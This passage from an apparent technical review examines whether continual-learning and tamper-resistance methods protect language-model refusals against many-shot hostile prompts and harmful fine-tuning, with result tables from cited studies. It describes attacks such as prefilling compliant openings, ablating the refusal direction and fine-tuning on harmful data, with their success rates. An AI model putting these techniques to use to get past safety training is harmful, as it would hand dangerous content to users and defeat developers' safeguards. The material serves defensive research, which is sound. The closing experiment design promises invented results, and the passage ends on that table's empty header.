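| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
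| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

When trained on the same data, MTSA and MUSE did no better than ordinary DPO on Llama and only somewhat better on Qwen. Much of their original advantage may therefore have come from their training conversations. ShallowDefend was safer on both models, but it roughly doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests and more than doubled Qwen's.

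### Continual learning or adversarial training?

These methods amount to adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it to respond correctly to them. A safety-trained model that complies after hundreds of harmful examples hasn't yet learned to refuse in that setting, so continual learning has nothing to preserve there. Rehearsal teaches a new skill, refusing after hostile examples, even though the refusals themselves are familiar.

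Continual learning techniques mostly protect the model's other abilities during this training. The ordinary conversations and number puzzles in Ackerman and Panickssery's training data work like replay, because they stop the new training from damaging skills the model already has. Shah and colleagues add a loss that compares the new model's activations on harmless prompts with the original model's, which is essentially Learning without Forgetting (LwF).

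During fine-tuning, a company can check every update against stored refusals, whatever data a customer uploads. Adversarial training offers no such check when the model reads a prompt, so its protection depends on how well the training attacks represent future ones. BCT's weaker results against trained attackers show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. A comparable test for hostile contexts would use many more examples than the training did, put them in new formats, and combine them with other attacks.

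## Can weight penalties, gradient projection or separate parameters work while a model reads?

A weight penalty can't act while a standard transformer reads a prompt, because reading doesn't update the weights. Gradient projection has a counterpart in correcting the activations that a prompt produces, and separate parameters have one in making the model treat supplied text differently from trusted instructions. Both counterparts have strengthened refusals or obedience to a system prompt in tests, but none of those tests used a long run of harmful examples. Newer architectures that update a memory by gradient steps as they read could use the original methods almost unchanged, but there is very little evidence about refusals in these architectures.

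### Why a penalty has nothing to act on

Elastic weight consolidation requires control of the optimiser, the part of a training program that changes the weights. A standard transformer doesn't run an optimiser while it reads.

A developer could instead try to penalise the implicit update, but computing it takes a second run without the examples. The practical option is to apply the penalty during training, which is roughly what activation consistency training does.

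### Removing a shift along the refusal direction

Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would damage an old skill. When a model reads a hostile context, the equivalent is to remove the part of the shift in its activations that weakens refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed a way to find that part. They calculated

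r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

A chat model stopped refusing many harmful requests when researchers removed one direction from its activations at every layer and token, and it refused harmless requests when they added that direction.

Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1, so that r̂ · h measures how strongly an activation h points towards refusal. Let h₀ be the activation for a harmful request on its own, and h₁ the activation for the same request after harmful examples. If r̂ · (h₁ − h₀) is negative, the examples have weakened the refusal signal, and this correction restores it:

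h_new = h₁ − [r̂ · (h₁ − h₀)] r̂

For example, suppose r̂ = (1, 0), h₀ = (4, 1) and h₁ = (1, 3). The shift along r̂ is −3, so the corrected activation is (4, 3). This restores the refusal signal to 4 and keeps the examples' effect on the second coordinate, which rose from 1 to 3. If the shift is positive, the rule leaves it unchanged, as A-GEM does with gradients that don't conflict with earlier tasks, so a context that reveals a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request can still cause a refusal.

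The correction requires h₀, so the model has to process each request twice, once with its context and once without. Some requests, such as "now do the next one", make no sense without their context. Setting the refusal signal to 4 every time would take less compute, but the model would then refuse harmless requests too, so a separate detector would be needed to determine when to apply the change.

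Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested steering with a detector of this kind. When the detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they added the refusal direction throughout the reply. On Falcon-Mamba, which uses a recurrent memory instead of attention, this cut one attack's success rate from 98.0% to 5.0%. But returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked just as well, so the steering itself added no protection. The method worked when they measured the direction in a layer's new output, but not when they measured it in the running total that every layer adds to.

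It isn't certain that hostile contexts weaken refusals along this direction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured a drift from harmful prompts towards harmless ones, which is suggestive, but they didn't measure the refusal direction itself. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that activations become less similar to the refusal direction under other attacks.

*HARC* (2026) separates the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction, which reflects whether the model represents a request as harmful. A role-play attack lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. An attack that rewrites the request lowered only the harmfulness signal, and one that disguises the request as code lowered both. Restoring only the refusal signal would therefore do nothing against the rewriting attack.

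Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could control refusal. Steering also works better on some models than others. When Shah and colleagues added the direction from their consistency training to GPT-OSS, the model refused 53% of attack prompts, but their tests of subtracting the direction and of harmless requests didn't pass manual inspection.

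Two training methods try to make refusal less dependent on a single direction in the model's activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* trains a model to refuse while that direction is missing, which simulates an attack without needing a large collection of attack prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains several independent refusal directions, so that an attack has to suppress all of them at once. Either method might help against hostile contexts, but neither corrects anything while the model reads.

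### Is safety separate enough to protect?

Projection is most useful if the part it protects affects little besides safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) found no such part in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions encode safety, a developer could use them to filter harmful changes out of later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then projected the resulting weight changes. The table compares the aligned model, the fine-tuned model after a projection that kept half of the directions, and the fine-tuned model without projection. GPT-4o-mini rated harm from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

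| Model | Maths accuracy: aligned | Half kept | All kept | Harm score: aligned | Half kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% | 55% | 60% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% | 65% | 73% | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

In the largest model, the projection removed six of the seven points gained in maths but only about half of the added harm. Using random directions instead of the alignment directions gave lower harm scores on all three models, with accuracy within three points.

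Ponkshe and colleagues also measured which kinds of training change the weights in similar directions. In the aligned models, the changes from training on maths and on harmful data overlapped most. Harmful training overlapped less with the weight change that reverses alignment, although both make a model less safe. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, so defences that filter out whole subspaces will also remove useful skills.

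This doesn't contradict the existence of a refusal direction, because they looked only at the directions with the most variation. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first ranges from −100 to 100 for all prompts, and the second is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The direction with the most variation is then the same for both groups, but the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. So the result is evidence against looking for safety in the directions with the most variation, but not against comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It also doesn't apply directly to A-GEM, which calculates a new gradient from stored refusals at every step instead of protecting a fixed subspace.

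Other studies do find refusal concentrated in certain parts of a network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places it in the MLP layers and the middle blocks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing selected weights from a few consecutive blocks disabled refusal about as well as removing them throughout the model, while the weights that produce harmful replies were more widely spread. But when Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their projections one layer at a time, they found no layer where safety could be separated from general learning. These findings can both hold if the blocks that refusal depends on also serve other functions. It would then be hard to protect refusal in those blocks without side effects, even though changing them could easily break it.

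### Ranking text by its source

Some continual learning methods give each task its own parameters, so training on a new task can't overwrite an old one. The closest equivalent while a model reads is to process trusted instructions differently from supplied text.

Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. OpenAI currently ranks system messages first, then messages from an application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally the results of tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message requires answers in French, the model should still follow a user's request for a short answer, but not a request for an answer in English.

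Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts like these, while another model kept writing new attacks. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its ordinary conversation got slightly worse, with the share of chats in which it beat an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

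A model trained in this way still has to work out which text came from whom. An embedding is the vector e that represents a token when it enters the network, and using separate embeddings for each source builds the distinction into the input. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector for the token's role, giving e + s_role. *ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data and leaves those of instructions unchanged. With two coordinates, a quarter turn changes (a, b) to (−b, a). Both methods give the same word a different vector depending on its source, and nothing written in the text can change that.

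### When the examples are earlier turns

Separate embeddings did badly when the conflict spanned several turns of a conversation. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a system message with rules for their replies and user messages that contradicted it. The table shows how often each model followed the system message, in percent.

| Model | Method | Conflict in a single turn | Conflict over several turns |
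|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ISE | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IHDec | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | VerIH | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | IHDec | 43.8 | 41.9 |

ISE helped in single turns but more than halved the score over several turns. Liu and colleagues think the earlier turns reinforced the format the user requested, which weakened the signal from the role embeddings. The ISE model was also worse at following instructions that didn't conflict (42.1% in single turns, compared with 66.1% for the original model), so some of its failures may come from a general loss of ability. VerIH, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about conflicts, held up much better.

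IHDec works without training the model. Before each token, it runs the model with and without the text from each role to measure how much that text affects the next token. If a lower-ranked role has more influence than a higher-ranked one, IHDec adjusts the token probabilities to favour the higher-ranked role. Like the projection above, it needs extra runs to compare the model's behaviour with and without some of the context.

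A hostile context differs from these tests in two ways. It may contain only examples, with no instruction for the system message to overrule. The refusals it overrides also come from training, so unless the system message states a safety policy, there may be no higher-ranked text for the model to follow. Training has had gaps even for conflicts between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that existing datasets contained no conflicts between two whole tasks, as opposed to conflicts over how to carry out a task.

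The ranking also has to cover the assistant's earlier replies, which the order in *IH-Challenge* omits. IHDec ranks them below the user's messages, and so does the format guide for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). This low ranking, along with the model's safety training, might help explain why GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to harmful examples in Dai and Patel's experiment.

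Whether separate embeddings could help probably depends on how the examples arrive. If someone pastes a fake conversation into a user message, every token gets the user's embedding, including those in the fake assistant replies. This reliably marks the replies as not written by the assistant, but the network may not use that information. *Position, Role or Label?* also cites an experiment in which models internally classified text by the role it sounded like, even when the text was injected under a different role.

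If a service lets customers write the assistant's earlier turns, the fake replies get the assistant's embedding and look genuine. The company running the model could avoid this by adding another role for replies that its servers have no record of generating. The model would then have to learn that such replies can show what a user wants but aren't evidence of how the model itself behaves.

That would be hard to learn, because the same text can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), an email contains a question about when a product will be released. The question is just information if the user wants a summary of new emails, but the model should act on it if the user asks for the emails to be answered. Examples of translations are also supposed to change what the model does next.

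### Memories that learn by gradient steps

Some recent architectures do have an optimiser that runs while they read. They keep a memory, often called fast weights, which changes with every token or block of tokens, while the rest of the weights stay fixed. DeltaNet is a simple version. Its memory is a matrix M that should return a value v when multiplied by a key k. The loss for one token is ½ ‖M k − v‖², and a gradient step with learning rate β gives

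M_new = M − β (M k − v) kᵀ

The part in brackets is the memory's error, so a token that the memory already predicts correctly changes nothing. Plain linear attention instead adds v kᵀ for every token, whatever the memory already contains. Released models now use these designs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, a family of open models, uses Gated DeltaNet in 75% of its layers and ordinary attention in the other 25%.

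Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old memory by a number γ between 0 and 1, which makes it fade. *ATMA* (2026) writes the full rule as

M_new = γ M (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. With γ = 1, this is the DeltaNet rule again. Other designs elaborate on the optimiser. Titans, from Google, uses a small neural network as its memory and adds momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), ordinary training also learns the step sizes and the memory's starting weights. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) has separate controls for erasing old content and writing new content.

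A weight penalty fits easily into these rules. Adding (λ/2) ‖M − M*‖² to the loss, where M* is a memory worth preserving, gives

M_new = M − β (M k − v) kᵀ − βλ (M − M*)

If M* is zero, the last term shrinks the memory by a constant factor, as a forgetting gate does. If M* is a safe memory, such as the learned starting weights or the memory after the model reads the system prompt, the rule becomes a form of elastic weight consolidation in which every entry is equally important.

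The difference matters for refusals, as the earlier one-weight model can illustrate. Its weight is now the memory, the key is always 1, and β is 0.1. The memory starts at −1 (refusing), and each harmful example has a value of +1 (complying).

| Harmful examples | No penalty | Pulled towards 0 (λ = 1) | Pulled towards −1 (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.80 |
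| 5 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

With a forgetting gate, the model starts complying at the fifth example instead of the seventh, because the gate erases the refusal too. With a penalty that pulls the memory back towards −1, no number of examples makes the model comply. But the memory then also moves only a quarter of the way towards anything else a user tries to teach it with the same key.

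Projection is more selective. If the model reads the memory with a key k_safe of length 1 for harmful requests, it could remove that part of each new key before writing, using k − (k · k_safe) k_safe in place of the final k in the DeltaNet rule. The memory's output for k_safe then can't change. This guarantee is exact, unlike A-GEM's, because the memory is linear. In practice, harmful requests wouldn't all use the same key, and each protected key leaves one fewer dimension for learning. In Qwen3.5, the examples could still affect the reply through the ordinary attention layers.

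### Have researchers tested refusals there?

None of the studies above tested these penalties or projections on refusals. The closest experiment is *Safin-1* (2026), by the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which adds separate parameters to the memory. Safin-1 is based on Qwen3.5 and saves a snapshot of its Gated DeltaNet memory every 512 tokens. For each new token, a router chooses which snapshots to read. In each layer involved, the team added a learned matrix, called the Safety State, to the snapshots. They trained only these matrices, which reading a prompt can't overwrite.

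They compared it with LoRA fine-tuning on the same data. The figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and programming.

| Model | Version | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 6.65 | 8.6 | 71.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | Safety State | 3.84 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
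| 4 billion parameters | LoRA | 5.33 | 13.6 | 69.1 |
| 35 billion parameters | Original | 5.89 | 17.6 | 82.1 |
| 35 billion parameters | Safety State | 2.81 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| 35 billion parameters | LoRA | 3.04 | 27.6 | 79.4 |

The Safety State prevented slightly more attacks than LoRA and caused much less over-refusal, though the larger model lost some ability with both methods. The training prompts contained at most 2,048 tokens of earlier conversation, all of it harmless, and the reported tests don't show how refusals change as harmful examples accumulate. A long hostile context might weaken the protection, because the router reads only the four highest-scoring states. A 50,000-token prompt creates about 100 snapshots that compete with the Safety State for those four places.

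The recurrent memory may still be the right place for a defence. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B read a text, then erased either what its attention layers had stored or what its recurrent memory had stored. With only the attention layers' record, the model could still retrieve facts from the text, but it followed an instruction about which language to use 1% of the time. With only the recurrent memory, it followed the instruction 70% of the time but couldn't retrieve any facts. The recurrent memory also preserved more of a persona described in the text.

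If a hostile context works by changing the model's persona, much of its effect may therefore pass through the recurrent memory. A penalty on that memory could limit the change in persona while the attention layers kept the facts. Afendulev and colleagues didn't test refusals, however. The same penalty could also weaken a persona that a developer had legitimately set in the system prompt.

Updating a model's ordinary weights while it is in use is a different technique. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that it weakens refusals. In some smaller models, this happened even when the model adapted only to the request itself.

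### Interference between tasks in one prompt

Continual learning can also take place entirely within a prompt that contains examples of several tasks. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed this for linear attention in which each token sees only earlier ones. Each task is a regression problem with its own weights w_s and the same number of examples. In the simplest case, with many examples per task, the model's estimate after t tasks is close to the average

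(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t) / t

The squared distance between this average and a task's true weights is the error that extra examples can't remove. Suppose a block of refusals has weight −1 and a block of compliant replies has weight +1. The estimate is −1 after the refusals, 0 after both blocks, and about 0.33 after a second compliant block. The refusals are still in the prompt, but they make up a smaller share of the average.

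Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With one example of classifying film reviews in the prompt, the model got 93.4% of reviews right. When an example of sorting news stories by topic was added after it, accuracy fell to 47.2%. With 19 examples of each task, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 53.6%, so more examples of both tasks helped only a little.

The theory doesn't explain why a refusal example works best at the end of a prompt. Its formula for the final answer weights every task equally, so moving the refusals from the start to the end makes no difference. Order could matter if a model's memory of earlier examples fades. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear-attention models retained earlier tasks less well than standard transformers did. In such models, refusal examples at the start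 of a prompt may fade, but so may the earliest harmful examples.

The theory applies to refusal examples placed in the prompt, not to refusal training, because its old tasks are in the prompt and not in the weights. Lee, in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, studied a case in which the older knowledge is in the weights. A linear-attention model trained on regression tasks whose weights varied around a common average μ. Its estimate for a task with weights w was proportional to

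α μ + κ w

where α is how much it relied on what the tasks had in common, and κ how much it relied on the prompt. Both grew at first. Later in training κ kept growing while α shrank towards zero, so the model came to depend on its prompt and ignore what it had learned before. If something similar happens to refusals in language models, a weight penalty could help after all, because the developer controls the optimiser during training and could penalise the loss of α.

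## Does protection against fine-tuning carry over to prompts?

Protection against fine-tuning carries over to prompts only partly, and in some of the clearest tests a method that resisted one kind of attack failed against the other. If harmful examples in a prompt acted like harmful fine-tuning, a model hardened against either should resist both. The published comparisons come close to testing this, but none uses the same harmful examples, in equal numbers, as both training data and a prompt for several versions of one model.

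### A weak point that both can reach

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much refusals depend on the first few tokens of a reply. They compared versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without alignment training, measuring how much the training had changed next-token probabilities at each position in a harmful reply. The change was much larger in the first few tokens than later on, where the aligned model continued the harmful text much as the unaligned one would.

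A little arithmetic shows why this is fragile:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) · P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose the second factor is 0.9. Refusal training can cut the product to 0.0009 by lowering only the first factor, to 0.001. But if something else makes the reply open with compliance, the chance of a harmful continuation is still 0.9.

Qi and colleagues found signs of this weakness in both prompting and fine-tuning. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful text 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. When they instead fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six, and the largest gradients came from the first few tokens. A hostile context could exploit the same weakness, since every example in it contains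 a reply that opens with compliance.

That somewhat supports the analogy, but two different processes can share a weak point. The remedies Qi and colleagues tried are better evidence of how much the two failures have in common.

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text. When attackers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, their success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. For attacks using text found by automated search, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still made the model unsafe, although in several cases attacks succeeded less often than they did against the original model.

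The other remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move the first five tokens. It multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

2σ(β_t · [log P_aligned(token) − log P_new(token)])

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β_t sets the strength of the limit. The multiplier starts at 1, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, a token that has become ten times more likely gets only 2% of its usual gradient. With β at 0.1, the setting for later tokens, it gets 89%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama's attack success was 4.6% with this limit and 88.9% without it.

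Deeper refusals helped a lot against prompts and a little against harmful fine-tuning. The limit on the first tokens worked very well during fine-tuning but, like a weight penalty, it can't act while the model reads a prompt. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as strongly as ordinary DPO, and the resulting models also held up better when an attacker supplied the opening of the response.

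### Do the same models resist both?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested many models against both kinds of attack. Most of the models had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The researchers made 64 of these from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology, and added one public model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six that change weights or activations.

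The table shows percent accuracy on four-choice biology questions for some of the methods, using the best version of each. Guessing would score 25%. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's. TAR trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
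|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Circuit breaking lost two points to the best prompt attack and 40 to the best attack on weights or activations. A model can therefore resist prompt attacks very well and still fail quickly when someone changes its weights. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but the model could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so its robustness may partly reflect general damage.

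Across all 65 models, the success rates of different prompt attacks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97). Their correlations with attacks on weights or activations were more varied and generally weaker. Three factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which Che and colleagues take as evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. However, the strongest factor separated harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless text behaved more like some of the prompt attacks.

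On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful stress test, because a model that resists it will probably resist prompts too. The result is little evidence of whether the two work in the same way, because a stronger attack will usually recover more than a weaker one whether or not they share a mechanism.

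There is less evidence on refusals. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with anything. Fine-tuning was more successful than the best prompt attack on all eight models trained to refuse. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack, but nine models are enough to detect only a strong correlation. The success of a proprietary multi-turn attack did correlate well with the success of attacks on weights and activations.

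Che and colleagues also tried many-shot prompts, but left them out of the results because these prompts consistently failed. A single gradient step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. If each example in a prompt acted like a gradient step, many examples should have raised accuracy more than one step did. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the training texts probably differed in content and format, and no published figures exist for the failed prompts.

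### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

A model that refuses a request usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so a hostile context only has to overcome the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had never learned the information, by training them from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These are the models that resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning.

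The researchers had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so the protection that had survived fine-tuning didn't stop them from using the same kind of knowledge in a prompt.

Models trained with circuit breaking, by contrast, resisted answering correctly even when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection. Models with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks, but none of the models resisted fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract.

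This is the clearest case of two protections that each block one route and leave the other open. The abstracts came from the same collection as the harmful fine-tuning texts, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference. But the prompt contained the one abstract with the answer, which made the task much easier than fine-tuning the model to remember facts scattered over about 24,000 documents. The result is strong evidence that prompts and weights are separate routes for facts, but weaker evidence that they are separate for refusals.

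O'Brien and colleagues also ran a smaller test on refusals, which is the nearest thing to a matched comparison of fine-tuning and prompting. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They drew the prompt examples and the fine-tuning data from the same set of harmful requests and replies, then scored the models on 250 other requests. Versions of the filtered model were slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, but substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt.

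Filtering helped with one of fine-tuning and few-shot prompting and hurt with the other, which suggests that examples act differently in the two. But fine-tuning also used far more data, with five passes over 3,900 examples, while the few-shot prompts in the main experiments had only 16. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

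They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. In a hostile context, a filtered model could therefore agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer, so tests with such contexts should score willingness and accuracy separately.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

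Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusals survive fine-tuning by practising against it. The best-known method is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Let attack(θ) be the weights that result from fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data. TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

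λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

For refusals, L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful reply. L_retain protects ordinary abilities, partly by keeping the model's internal states on harmless text close to their earlier values. At each step, the program simulates attacks, measures how badly the attacked copies behave, and adjusts the original weights to make those copies safer.

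In the earlier one-weight model, each harmful training example closes a tenth of the remaining distance to +1, so a weight that starts at −1 (refusing) crosses zero at the seventh example. Suppose TAR simulates ten examples and requires the weight to be at −1 after them. The starting weight w must then satisfy

1 − 0.9¹⁰ · (1 − w) = −1

which gives w ≈ −4.7. From there, the weight crosses zero at the 17th example. With one weight, TAR can only move the starting point, which is like raising the intercept, and the protection doesn't last long beyond the attack it practised on. A large network might also find weights from which harmful gradients lead nowhere useful, which would be like a gentler slope. If prompts worked in the same way as fine-tuning, this model would also need 17 harmful examples in its prompt instead of seven.

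TAR had a modest effect on refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average attack success was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. It was much better at suppressing biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy after attack was 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% without it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a newer method of this kind, PATCHER, which is still vulnerable to fine-tuning with certain learning rates and optimisers.

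Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to resist fine-tuning and explicitly excluded prompt attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested how models with this kind of defense behave without any fine-tuning. Besides TAR, they studied SEAM, which trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning a SEAM model on harmful data should therefore damage its general abilities.

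One test prefilled the model's reply with a short compliant opening. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, for three sizes of Llama model.

| Parameters | Original: request alone | Original: with opening | SEAM: request alone | SEAM: with opening | TAR: request alone | TAR: with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 | 30 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
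| 3 billion | 16 | 37 | 3 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 billion | 13 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

SEAM and TAR both seem to give some protection against the opening. With SEAM, the opening still raised attack success at every model size, but to a lower level than in the original model. With TAR, the opening made little difference. Both methods also train the model to prefer or produce refusals, so some of the benefit may come from that rather than from resistance to fine-tuning. The benefit also depended on the requests. On HarmBench, the 8-billion-parameter TAR model complied with 29% of requests that had no opening, compared with 7% for the original model.

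Removing the refusal direction from the 8-billion-parameter models was much more effective. On BeaverTails, this attack succeeded on 85% of requests for the original model, 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR, counting a request as a success if any of 96 settings worked. TAR's advantage is uncertain on HarmBench, where Kuo and colleagues report 33% attack success in their main results but 77% in a later analysis of what seems to be the same test.

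Neither of these attacks teaches the model through examples, so they don't show how a model protected by TAR or SEAM would behave in a hostile context. Che and colleagues also tried many-shot prompts, but these failed on every model, so they don't show which protection is better.

Conversely, work on prompt attacks can leave out fine-tuning. *HARC* trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions become active together, both when it reads harmful requests and when it writes harmful replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks by more than three quarters. But the method covers only prompt attacks, and the paper explicitly leaves harmful fine-tuning out of scope.

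In tests of refusals by Tamirisa and colleagues, circuit breaking again resisted prompt attacks but not fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time, the highest rate of any method tested.

### The same examples by both routes

A direct test would start with one open model trained to refuse and make five versions of it. The first would have no further protection, the second would have replay, the third distillation, and the fourth tamper-resistant training. The fifth would train on hostile contexts, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's work.

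Replay and distillation act during later training, so testing them requires a further round of fine-tuning. The researchers could fine-tune every version of the model on the same harmless task, such as maths, using replay or distillation only in the versions that test those methods. They would apply tamper-resistant training and context training after this task, so that it couldn't weaken their effects. They would then switch off any protection still running, so that the test measured only what had become part of the weights.

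Each version would receive the same harmful examples in the same order, once in its prompt and once as fine-tuning data. The number of examples would double from 1 to 256, with a fresh copy of the model for each fine-tuning run and a single pass through the data. The test requests would be new to every version. For each count, the researchers would record three things:

- the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, with the first few tokens reported separately
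- the share of written replies that comply, and how accurate those replies are
- accuracy on ordinary questions, to detect general damage

Researchers could get almost any result if they chose the learning rate afterwards. They should set it using only the unprotected version, so that fine-tuning and prompting overcome its refusals at about the same number of examples, and then keep that rate for the other four versions. The analogy can then be tested as a prediction that if a training example and a prompt example are equivalent in one version, they should stay roughly equivalent in the others. A second set of runs should vary the rate, since tamper-resistant training is known to be sensitive to it. *TamperBench* (2026) already does this kind of sweep in its fine-tuning attacks on open models.

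The table gives invented results for the number of examples at which each version complies with half of the requests.

| Version | As fine-tuning data | In the prompt, if the processes are separate |
|---|---|---|
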